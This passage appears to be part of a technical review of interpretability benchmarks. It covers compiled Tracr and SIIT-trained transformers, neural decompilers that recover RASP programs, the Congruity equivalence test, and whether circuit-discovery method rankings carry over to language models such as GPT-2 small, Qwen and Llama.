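*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports a perfect score on compiled models for finding parts of attention heads. This score does not measure whether learned features match program variables such as `is_x`.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares learned features with known parts of a network rather than with variables of a program. The output of each MLP layer is the sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The paper compares a sparse autoencoder, trained to rebuild this output, with a transcoder, trained to predict it from the layer's input. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for the transcoder. This suggests that using the input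 as well as the output helps a method recover how an MLP layer is built. Recovering `is_x` would also require finding a vector with the right meaning.

Gupta and colleagues did not compare sparse autoencoders because their models have too few features for superposition. They did not test alignment search either, since all five of their methods search for circuits. Lžičař tested candidate directions, and Sutter and colleagues used networks that had no compiled program to check results against. None of these studies measured how often a probe, DAS or a sparse autoencoder finds the variables of a compiled program.

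### When the test repeats the training

The INTERPBENCH models are not ideal for comparing methods that locate a program's variables, because their training favors methods based on interchange interventions. Gupta and colleagues trained the main models to 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so running the same kind of intervention on the same components and inputs mainly confirms that the training worked.

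The training doesn't help linear probes in the same way, because it doesn't require an MLP layer to store `is_x` along a single direction. The layer can encode the variable in a complicated way, as long as later layers can decode it. A linear probe could therefore fail on a model where an interchange intervention scores 100%, and the difference would partly reflect how the researchers trained the model.

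This training helps DAS somewhat, because swapping a component's whole output already works. But the training doesn't determine which direction within the component carries the variable, so if DAS finds a single direction with a high IIA, there is no label to compare it with. If DAS finds no such direction, the variable may be spread over several directions or stored non-linearly.

Rotated Tracr models avoid this problem because their weights come directly from the program and the right directions are known. But the compiler stores every variable linearly, which favors linear probes and DAS. The models also have no superposition, so they can't be used to test how well a sparse autoencoder handles it.

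## Tests of recovering the whole program

A decompilation method must recover a transformer's whole program from its weights alone, which is harder than finding a circuit or locating a variable. For a Tracr model, the correct output is the RASP source code it was compiled from.

Someone who knows Tracr well could write a decompiler by hand, because the compiler assembles every model from the same small set of blocks. But Baker (2023) points out in *Inverse Tracr* that a handwritten decompiler would work only on Tracr models and be of little use on trained ones. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to translate weights into programs, hoping that a learned decompiler could adapt to less tidy weights.

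### Half a million programs with their weights

To learn the translation, a network needs many examples of weights paired with a description of what they compute. Few such pairs exist for trained transformers, because describing even one transformer can take an expert weeks. Researchers can generate pairs with Tracr instead. A script writes a random program and Tracr compiles it into weights, usually in less than a second.

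Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated programs from a pool of variables that at first held only `tokens` and `indices`. Their script repeatedly picked a RASP function, filled its inputs with random variables from the pool, and added the result to the pool. After a while, it also removed variables from the pool once it had used them. Most functions take several inputs and give one output, so the pool shrank until one variable remained, which became the program's output.

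They discarded programs that caused errors, took too long to compile or failed Tracr's validator. According to a blog post about the project, *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, this removed most of the generated programs, so the rest may cover only part of what RASP can express. The final dataset had about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, and the compiled transformers had 8 to 42 weight matrices.

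The decompiler receives each weight matrix as one token, a flattened list of numbers with a short code for the matrix's type, layer and head. It writes each line of the program as four tokens, one for the function and three for its inputs, with a blank for any unused input. In this format, frac_prevs would take 12 tokens. The network has the same general design as Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, with one half that reads the weights and another that writes the program one token at a time.

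### What the decompiler recovered

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it predicted each token of the program from the correct preceding tokens. In the other, it had to continue from its own output, as it would with an unknown model.

| Decompiler's output | Continuing the true program | Continuing its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source | 30% | 26% |
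| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Gives the same outputs as the source | 41% | 73% |

(The paper's abstract combines the 30% from one test with the 73% from the other.)

The decompiler wrote far more working programs when it continued from its own output. A likely reason is that independent lines can come in either order. If the decompiler would have written line B first but is given line A, its next prediction may not fit. When it continues from its own earlier lines, it can stay consistent with them.

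Some differences from the source are harmless. In one case, the decompiler wrote "*x* if *x* is positive, otherwise 0" where the source had the absolute value of *x*. Because *x* was a count and could never be negative, both functions gave the same result.

But matching outputs don't guarantee that the decompiler found the right program. If it returned the version of frac_prevs that counts the tokens other than "x" and subtracts, it would pass this test even though the original model's weights contain no subtraction. A stricter test would compile the returned program and compare its weights with the original's, allowing for a different order of dimensions. Thurnherr and Riesen don't report this comparison, so the share of correct decompilations is probably between 26% and 73%.

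The 73% is also less impressive than it looks because the programs were random. About 60% of the programs in the dataset gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, and a significant fraction returned nothing at every position. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* reports that the decompiler also recovered more complex behaviour, but doesn't give separate figures for it. The decompiler could also have memorised some of the programs it matched exactly, since about 5% of the programs were exact duplicates and the paper doesn't mention removing test programs that also occurred in the training data.

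Increasing the training set from 50,000 programs to about 550,000 raised the share of programs the decompiler reproduced exactly from about 15% to 30.6%, both measured when it was continuing the true program. The decompiler was still roughly a thousand times larger than the models it could decompile. Even a correct answer wasn't easy to read, since a person could need several minutes to work out what a program of 5 to 12 lines does.

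### Earlier experiments with meta-models

Langosco and colleagues had worked on the same idea using meta-models, networks that take another network's weights as input. According to Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024), they used meta-models to detect hidden backdoors in image classifiers and to write RASP code for Tracr models. Baker's master's thesis, which Langosco supervised, describes experiments with RASP in detail.

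Baker trained meta-models on three kinds of network. The first two were ordinary Tracr models and compressed models with half as many dimensions in the residual stream. For the third, he started from random weights and trained every parameter to match the outputs of each layer of a Tracr model. He called these models "natural", although ordinary training doesn't specify what each layer of a transformer should output.

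| Networks to decompile | Examples | Tokens correct | Programs with over 90% of tokens correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained to match a compiled model | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

The share of correct tokens makes these results look better than they are. Baker's format fills unused inputs with a blank token and ends each line with the name of a new variable, and a meta-model could often predict both without using the weights. He gives no score for a meta-model that doesn't use the weights, so we can't tell how much of the 60% depends on them. But if the meta-model leaves out one line, all the later lines shift and count as wrong even if their content is right.

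Small errors usually involved the wrong variable or the wrong elementwise function, such as "less than" instead of "at most". In worse cases, the meta-model missed whole elementwise operations, especially when Tracr had combined several into one MLP layer.

Sometimes no decompiler can recover every line of the original program from the weights. If a program adds 1 to a variable and then adds 2, Tracr can merge the two steps into the same lookup table it would build for adding 3, so the weights don't show how many lines the program had. A test that accepts only the original text will therefore reject some answers that describe the model perfectly.

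Thurnherr and Riesen recovered many more programs exactly than Baker did, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Baker's programs could have up to 15 lines, and his meta-models predicted the whole program in one pass, without using their own output as input. Whole-program scores also fall quickly as programs get longer. If a decompiler gets each token right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recover only 74% of 30-token programs exactly.

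### The program or the compiler's layout?

A decompiler trained on Tracr models could succeed by recognizing the compiler's regular layout. In the frac_prevs model, the rule for attending to the current and all earlier positions appears in W_QK as a triangle of equal numbers, surrounded mostly by zeros. A decompiler can learn that this shape means `<=`. In a trained transformer, the same rule could be spread over thousands of small weights with no visible shape.

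Rotating the residual stream would be a clean way to check this. If R is the rotation, the attention matrix becomes

Rᵀ W_QK R

Rotating the weights removes the triangle, but the source program is still the correct output. If a decompiler recovered a program from the original weights but not from the rotated ones, it must have relied on the layout. Researchers could then retrain it on randomly rotated models to see whether it can learn to work without the layout. Neither Baker nor Thurnherr and Riesen report testing rotated models.

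Baker's compressed models come closest to such a check, and accuracy fell on them. But he also had far fewer examples, used smaller meta-models and struggled with overfitting, and he says he isn't sure whether compression itself caused the drop. Inaccurate labels could also explain it, since the compressed sorting model that Lindner and colleagues examined had replaced one of its program's encodings with a different one.

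Models trained with SIIT would be a harder test because their weights look more like those of ordinary networks. But producing enough of them to train a decompiler would take too long. At one hour per model, 533,000 models would take a single GPU about 60 years. Researchers could more realistically train a decompiler on compiled models, which are much faster to produce, and use the existing SIIT models only for testing.

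Another test is to break a model while leaving its weights looking much the same. Atkinson trained a meta-model to identify which of 1,000 classes a small image classifier recognized, then shuffled the classifiers' neurons without moving the matching weights, which should ruin their behaviour. The meta-model did worse but still far better than chance, so it was relying partly on general statistics of the weights. A similar test on Tracr models could shuffle the hidden units between an MLP's two weight matrices. If the decompiler still returned the original program, its output would describe a computation the weights no longer perform.

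Later research mostly doesn't use compiled models. *Meta-Models* (2024) trains a meta-model on another model's activations instead of its weights, using tasks such as detecting emotions and languages, and tests whether it can also detect lying. The language models that translated Goworek and colleagues' Breakout network needed no special training, but that network wasn't a transformer.

### Extracting programs from trained transformers

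One way to get a program from a trained transformer is to design the transformer to be easy to convert. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a modified transformer of this kind in *Learning Transformer Programs*. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead started from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way. They rewrote the model itself as a program and then simplified the program, rather than training a decompiler on examples.

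The program is in D-RASP, a variant of RASP whose selectors can give positions different weights, as real attention does. The first step is to express each attention head in terms of tokens and positions rather than dimensions of the residual stream. If E holds the embedding vectors of the tokens and P those of the positions, one per row, a head in the first layer has four tables of scores:

E W_QK Eᵀ, E W_QK Pᵀ, P W_QK Eᵀ, P W_QK Pᵀ

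The first table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the last does the same for positions. Rotating the stream doesn't change these tables, because the rotations in the embeddings cancel those in W_QK. In a rotated frac_prevs model, the position table would still show the triangle.

Later layers also take the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs as input, so the method creates a separate variable for every path through the network. The resulting program reproduces the model exactly if each layer normalization can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. But for a transformer with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the program would have 16,201,616 lines.

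The second step makes the program readable:

1. Learned gates remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output, much as edge-level subnetwork probing removes edges. The method does this in stages, so it never has to write out the full program. It also fits the linear replacements for layer normalization.
2. The method tries to replace each MLP with a simple operation from a library, such as one that puts a 1 at the largest entry of a vector and 0 elsewhere.
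3. It tries to replace the tables of scores with simple rules, such as "the key equals the query". If no rule fits, a person has to interpret the table.

For the task of finding the most frequent character, only three lines remained. The program averages the one-hot tokens so far, which gives the frequency of each character, and outputs the character with the highest frequency.

Huang and colleagues had no source program to compare with their results, so they measured how often the extracted program and the original model made the same predictions. An input counted as a match only if the two agreed at every position on which the model had been trained. They called the decompilation successful if at least one program matched the model on 90% of inputs, and they kept the shortest such program.

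They trained models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on the longer inputs. Decompilation succeeded only when the model could handle these lengths:

| Tasks | Model handles longer inputs | Decompiled | Model fails on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
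| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

One of the programs checks brackets that can be nested up to four deep. It averages the one-hot tokens to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS. Because BOS occurs exactly once, its share is 1 divided by the number of tokens, which Tracr also uses for counting. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of BOS. After BOS and four opening brackets, the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5, so both sides equal 4/5 and the program forbids a fifth opening bracket.

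The sorting program differs from the one that Lindner and colleagues compiled, which computes each number's place in the sorted list. The trained model doesn't need to compute places because it writes the sorted list one number at a time, each time looking for the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. When sorting 10, 15, 4, 9, for example, it attends mainly to 9 after writing 4. A tester who assumed that every sorting model works like the compiled one would have marked this program wrong.

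Agreement with the model is weaker evidence than a match with known source code. The extracted programs come from the model's own weights, so they can't be just any program with the right outputs. But the pruning can still keep the wrong parts, as edge-level subnetwork probing did on models with known circuits. Huang and colleagues also found that different random seeds and pruning penalties could give different, though often similar, programs.

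A failed decompilation is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues argue that models which fail on longer inputs probably don't contain a short program to extract. When they required agreement only on inputs of the training length, they could decompile only some of these models. However, the method also failed on 5 of the 14 language models that handled longer inputs. Those models may use something more complicated than a short program, or they may contain one that the method missed. For brackets nested up to three deep, for example, the method failed when replacing layer normalization, while the models for depths of two, four and twelve gave similar programs.

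Compiled and SIIT models could help separate these explanations, because they contain a known program. Running the extraction on them would show how often it misses the program, and whether a program that passes the 90% threshold is the right one. Compiled models would be the easier test, since they have no layer normalization to replace.

### Comparing models without naming the program

A researcher may only need to know whether two models work the same way. For example, if a small model and a large one run the same algorithm, explaining the small one would be enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a method for testing this equivalence without first explaining either model.

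The method, called Congruity, creates variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden activations into another's. If models A and B use different algorithms, a variant of A should resemble another variant of A more than a variant of B. If they use the same algorithm, it should not be consistently closer to either.

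Each round makes this comparison once for A and once for B, and adds a point whenever a model's own variant is at least as close. If *s* is the total after *n* rounds, the score is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

When a model's own variant is always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0. When the result is down to chance, *s*/*n* and the score are both about 1. The score would also be 1 if the comparison always favoured A's own variants and never B's, so the two counts are worth checking separately.

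To test Congruity on models whose programs were known, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with the expected order, and two count to find duplicates. They built a transformer for each program and used SIIT to train 100 variants of it. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them.

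Congruity was high between variants of the same program and low between variants of different programs. It also reflected broader similarities, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

These results are encouraging, but SIIT produced all the variants, so they may resemble each other more than independently trained models with the same algorithm would. The linear comparison could also separate models that differ only in how they store a variable. A linear map can turn a one-hot code for places 0, 1 and 2 into a single number, but no linear map can do the reverse. A sorting model that stores places as numbers might therefore look different from one that uses one-hot codes, even if both follow the same program.

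The researchers also applied Congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia models that identify indirect objects. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task, while models within each family use similar ones. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because the researchers used the published circuits to decide which components they could change.

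Congruity could help identify a model's program from a list of candidates, although it doesn't return a program itself. A researcher could write several candidate programs, train SIIT variants of each, and compare the variants with an unknown model. This would avoid translating weights into code, but it could only identify a program that the researcher had included.

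## How far the built models differ from trained ones

Compiled models differ from language models in ways that can make an interpretability method look better or worse than it is. Lindner and colleagues list many of these differences themselves. Training with SIIT removes some of them and keeps others:

| | Compiled with Tracr | Trained with SIIT (INTERPBENCH) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
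| Weights | mostly zero | mostly nonzero | mostly nonzero |
| Directions of variables | one dimension per number or category | left to training | left to training, often overlapping |
| Attention | all or nothing | left to training | graded |
| Normalization | none | none | before each layer |
| Tasks | one | one | many |
| Output | a number or a category | usually a number or a category | probabilities for the next token |

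### How the differences affect each method

Weights of zero make inactive components easier for any method to find, but they also make the method's settings hard to choose. With zero ablation, ACDC finds the exact frac_prevs circuit at any threshold between 0 and about 0.10, because deleting a false edge changes nothing. In a language model, unimportant edges have small effects rather than none, so the threshold matters a great deal. A researcher who tuned ACDC on frac_prevs would therefore learn almost nothing about what threshold to use on a language model. Gupta and colleagues raise this objection to Tracr models in general.

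The tidy layout of variables helps methods that examine one dimension at a time. Rotating the residual stream takes this advantage away.

All-or-nothing attention can make a good method look bad because it leaves the softmax with almost no slope. When the compiled sorting model is given the input 3, 1, 2, the first output position reads from the token 1, which has an attention score of 100, while BOS has 50 and the other tokens have 0. The weight *a* on the token 1 is only about 2 × 10⁻²² below 1, so the slope of the softmax at this point, *a*(1 − *a*), is also about 2 × 10⁻²².

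Suppose we replace the `place` values that the head reads with those from the input 1, 3, 2. The first position then reads from the first token, and its output changes from 1 to 3. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the scores by the slope, which is close to zero here, so it predicts almost no change. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points along the path, so it detects the change only if a point falls near the middle, where the two scores cross. A language model's head that gives a token 60% of its attention has a slope of 0.24, which is large enough for EAP to detect the effect easily.

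The lack of normalization makes connections simpler than they are in a language model. Tan and colleagues point out that one fixed matrix, the product of the sender's output weights and the receiver's input weights, describes each connection exactly in these models. A fixed matrix is no longer exact with normalization, which rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the input. For example, a simplified version of normalization might divide the stream by its length. If one component writes 3 in the first dimension and another writes 4 in the second, the length is 5 and later layers read 0.6 in the first dimension. If we remove the second component, they read 1 there, although that component never wrote to the first dimension. Tests on compiled or SIIT models can't show how well a method handles this side effect.

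A model built for one task carries no unrelated information in its residual stream, whereas predicting the next token involves many subtasks, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Having a single task probably helps methods that look for large or similar activations, since there are no unrelated activations to confuse with the relevant ones, but it leaves sparse autoencoders with too few features to separate.

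Compiled models also differ from trained ones in how they produce outputs. According to Lindner and colleagues, circuits in real models often consist of components that make particular tokens more or less likely, which RASP can't express. Tracr only ensures that the right category gets the highest score, so the margin by which it wins has no meaning in the program, but that margin still affects methods that compare output probabilities. A compiled program also doesn't need components that work against the right answer, like the heads in GPT-2 small that ACDC discards when it uses the logit difference. Tests on compiled models therefore can't reveal that a method discards such components.

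### Measuring realism

Gupta and colleagues measured how closely built models resemble "natural" transformers, their term for small transformers they trained on the inputs and correct outputs of the same tasks. The natural transformers therefore aren't language models either.

For frac_prevs, the researchers made a histogram of each model's weights in the output matrix of the first MLP layer and compared the histograms using the KL divergence. They also ran ACDC on models for five tasks at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they replaced everything that ACDC rejected with its average activation and measured the model's accuracy. They then calculated how strongly the models' accuracy curves correlated.

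| Compared with natural models | Tracr | SIIT | Plain IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between weight histograms, frac_prevs | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between accuracy curves, average of five tasks | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

SIIT models are much closer to natural models than compiled models are on both measures. Correlations were also consistently higher for SIIT than for Tracr in a comparison on 11 randomly selected tasks.

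Models with similar weight histograms can have different mechanisms, because a histogram doesn't show where each weight is. Suppose an output matrix connects one hidden unit to `is_x` with a weight of 1, and all its other weights are 0. Moving the 1 to another row connects the wrong unit and breaks the model, but the histogram stays the same, so the KL divergence is 0. Gupta and colleagues also don't report the divergence between two natural models with different starting weights, so we can't tell whether 0.16 is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

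The correlation between accuracy curves is more relevant to a tester because it involves running a circuit-discovery method. However, accuracy tends to fall in any model as ACDC rejects more of it, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. If one model's accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 as the threshold rises, and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15, the correlation is 1 even though the accuracies differ by as much as 0.4. ACDC could also have kept entirely different components in the two models.

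The SIIT models in these comparisons also differed slightly from those in the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues gave them the same number of heads as the compiled models to make the comparison fair. The benchmark's models have extra heads outside the circuit, which are a large part of why those models are a harder test.

Plain IIT models score at least as high as SIIT models on these measures of realism, even though components outside their labelled circuits affect their answers. The measures therefore can't be used to check whether a model's labelled circuit is correct. Gupta and colleagues think IIT may score higher because it leaves the other components unrestricted, but they warn that the difference is too small to support a substantial claim. If their explanation is right, making the labels more reliable also makes the models less realistic, because SIIT penalizes spreading a computation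 over many components, which ordinary training allows.

These measures also don't test whether a trained model runs the same program. The sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a trained transformer differed from the compiled one, so a built model can have realistic weights and still run an algorithm that ordinary training wouldn't produce.

ACDC did better on compiled models than on SIIT models, even more consistently when it had to find components than when it had to find edges. SIIT circuits do seem harder to find, but that alone doesn't make them a more realistic test. For edges, some of the difference may come from errors in the SIIT models' labels.

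Surface measures have misled interpretability researchers elsewhere. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with random weights, which are unlikely to compute anything interesting. Many of the resulting features still scored as meaningful on automated metrics.

The way researchers plant a known answer can also affect how easy it is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied "model organisms", language models trained to have a particular quirk. It translated differences in activations into words and had another language model judge which of the top 100 words were relevant to the quirk. How visible the quirk was depended strongly on the training method. The planted answers were behaviours rather than circuits, but the result is a reason to be careful with benchmarks such as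 INTERPBENCH, whose models all come from one training procedure.

### What a pass or a failure predicts

Lindner and colleagues regard passing a test on compiled models as a minimum requirement. Compiled models will always be simpler than language models and are more likely to fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers, so a method can pass by exploiting their simplicity. Gupta and colleagues also accept that results on their small models may not hold for larger ones.

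The INTERPBENCH paper draws a much stronger conclusion from a method's failure than from its success. It describes the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis" and argues that a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. This follows only if the small models are easier for the method in every way that matters. Lindner and colleagues mention a possible exception, which is that a method might rely on properties that real models have and compiled models lack.

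Very small gradients may explain EAP's poor results on the 16 main INTERPBENCH models. For 14 of these models, Gupta and colleagues applied EAP to the cross-entropy loss. The slope of this loss with respect to the right answer's logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. The slope is therefore −0.1 when *p* is 0.9, but only −0.000001 when *p* is 0.999999. Because EAP combines many inputs, one input of the first kind can count as much as 100,000 of the second. The ranking of the edges may then depend on the few inputs where *p* is lowest. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain how small gradients could change the ranking instead of just shrinking every edge's score.

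Language models are rarely so certain, and measuring the logit difference also avoids the problem, because its slope doesn't vanish as the model becomes more confident. *MIB* used the logit difference, and EAP's circuits for the indirect-object task reproduced the behaviour of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly. EAP is therefore a counterexample to the claim by Gupta and colleagues if "faithful" has its usual meaning of preserving the model's behaviour. If it means finding the true circuit, nobody can check the claim on these language models, because their true circuits are unknown.

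Other failures are more likely to carry over to trained models. For example, HISP fails to find redundant heads, which should also matter in GPT-2 small because it has backup heads. A failure on a built model is good evidence against a method when the cause of the failure also exists in language models.

We can often find out why a method failed by changing the built model. For example, lowering Tracr's attention multiplier from 100 to 10 would still give the right token 99.3% of the attention in the sorting example, but would raise the slope of the softmax from about 10⁻²² to 0.007. If EAP then found the edge, its earlier failure would have been due to the compiler's extreme attention scores. With SIIT, a tester could stop training earlier or switch to the logit difference.

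### Do rankings carry over to language models?

If built models are a good guide, the methods that do best on them should also do best on language models. The most direct evidence comes from *MIB*, which tested ten methods on the indirect-object task, using one SIIT model and several language models.

The scores aren't the same on both sides. For the SIIT model, *MIB* computed an AUROC from the known edges. For the language models, it measured how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's. If *m*(C) is the logit difference of a circuit C, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

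f(C) = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(N) − *m*(∅))

A value of 1 is a perfect match. The overall score is the area between f and 1 as the share of edges kept, *k*, goes from 0 to 1:

gap = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| d*k*

A smaller gap is better. Circuits that keep at least 20% of the edges make up 80% of this range, so the gap mostly reflects circuits far larger than the true circuits in INTERPBENCH.

| Method | SIIT model, AUROC | GPT-2 small, gap | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, gap | Llama 3.1 8B, gap |
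|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned replacement values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – |
| Learned edge masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
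| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |

The version of EAP-IG that averages over activations does well everywhere, and choosing whole nodes does fairly badly everywhere. The order of the methods between them changes a lot. Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of swapping each edge separately, does best on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen and worse than random on the SIIT model. *MIB* suggests this could be because the method is slow and so ran on fewer examples, and notes that testing edges one at a time can misjudge what happens when many change together. On the SIIT model, inaccurate edge labels could be another reason.

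The information flow routes method doesn't intervene on the model. It keeps an edge when the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. On the SIIT model, it works as well as one version of EAP-IG, but on Llama it is worse than random. This may be because the SIIT model does only one task, so a large contribution to the residual stream is likely to matter for that task, while in a language model it may serve some other purpose.

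We can summarize the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models put the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from *MIB*'s rounded scores, it gives:

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|
| SIIT model and GPT-2 small | about 0 | 0.35 |
| SIIT model and Qwen | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen | 0.47 | 0.89 |

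When all ten methods are included, their ranking on the SIIT model predicts their ranking on Qwen better than their ranking on GPT-2 small does. This depends entirely on exact edge patching. Without that method, the rankings on the two language models agree closely with each other and much less with the ranking on the SIIT model. All of these correlations are rough, because there are so few methods and several are versions of EAP.

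The language models may also agree more because *MIB* scored both by behaviour. Tan and colleagues measured the same gap on their 16 built models, which allows a small check. On those models, edge-level subnetwork probing and EAP-IG did much better than EAP. On the indirect-object task, learned edge masks and EAP-IG also beat EAP by a wide margin on Qwen, but the three kinds of method tie on GPT-2 small. On multiple-choice questions, EAP beats learned masks on Qwen, with a gap of 0.07 against 0.20. So using the same score brings the results for the built models and Qwen closer together on one task, but the ranking of methods changes between tasks even within Qwen.

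Method rankings also differ between built models. EAP came last of five methods on the original INTERPBENCH models, but on *MIB*'s SIIT model it slightly outscored the version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs. A ranking from one set of built models might not predict the ranking on another, let alone on a language model. *MIB* left out ACDC, which did best on the original models, so its table can't show whether ACDC would also do best on the SIIT model.

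Newer methods developed for language models may show little improvement on built models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on *MIB*. SIIT trains the components outside the circuit to have no effect when swapped, which should leave few unstable effects to filter out. A test on INTERPBENCH could therefore miss an improvement that matters in practice.

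Results for methods that locate variables can't yet be compared between built and trained models, because *MIB* tested these methods only on language models. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall there, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. For example, one task was to find the variable in Gemma-2 2B that holds the answer to an easy science question. Averaged over layers, interventions gave the predicted result 88% of the time with DAS, 82% with selected neurons and 70% with selected autoencoder features. Running the same three methods on rotated Tracr models, where the right directions are known, would show whether the methods rank in the same order.
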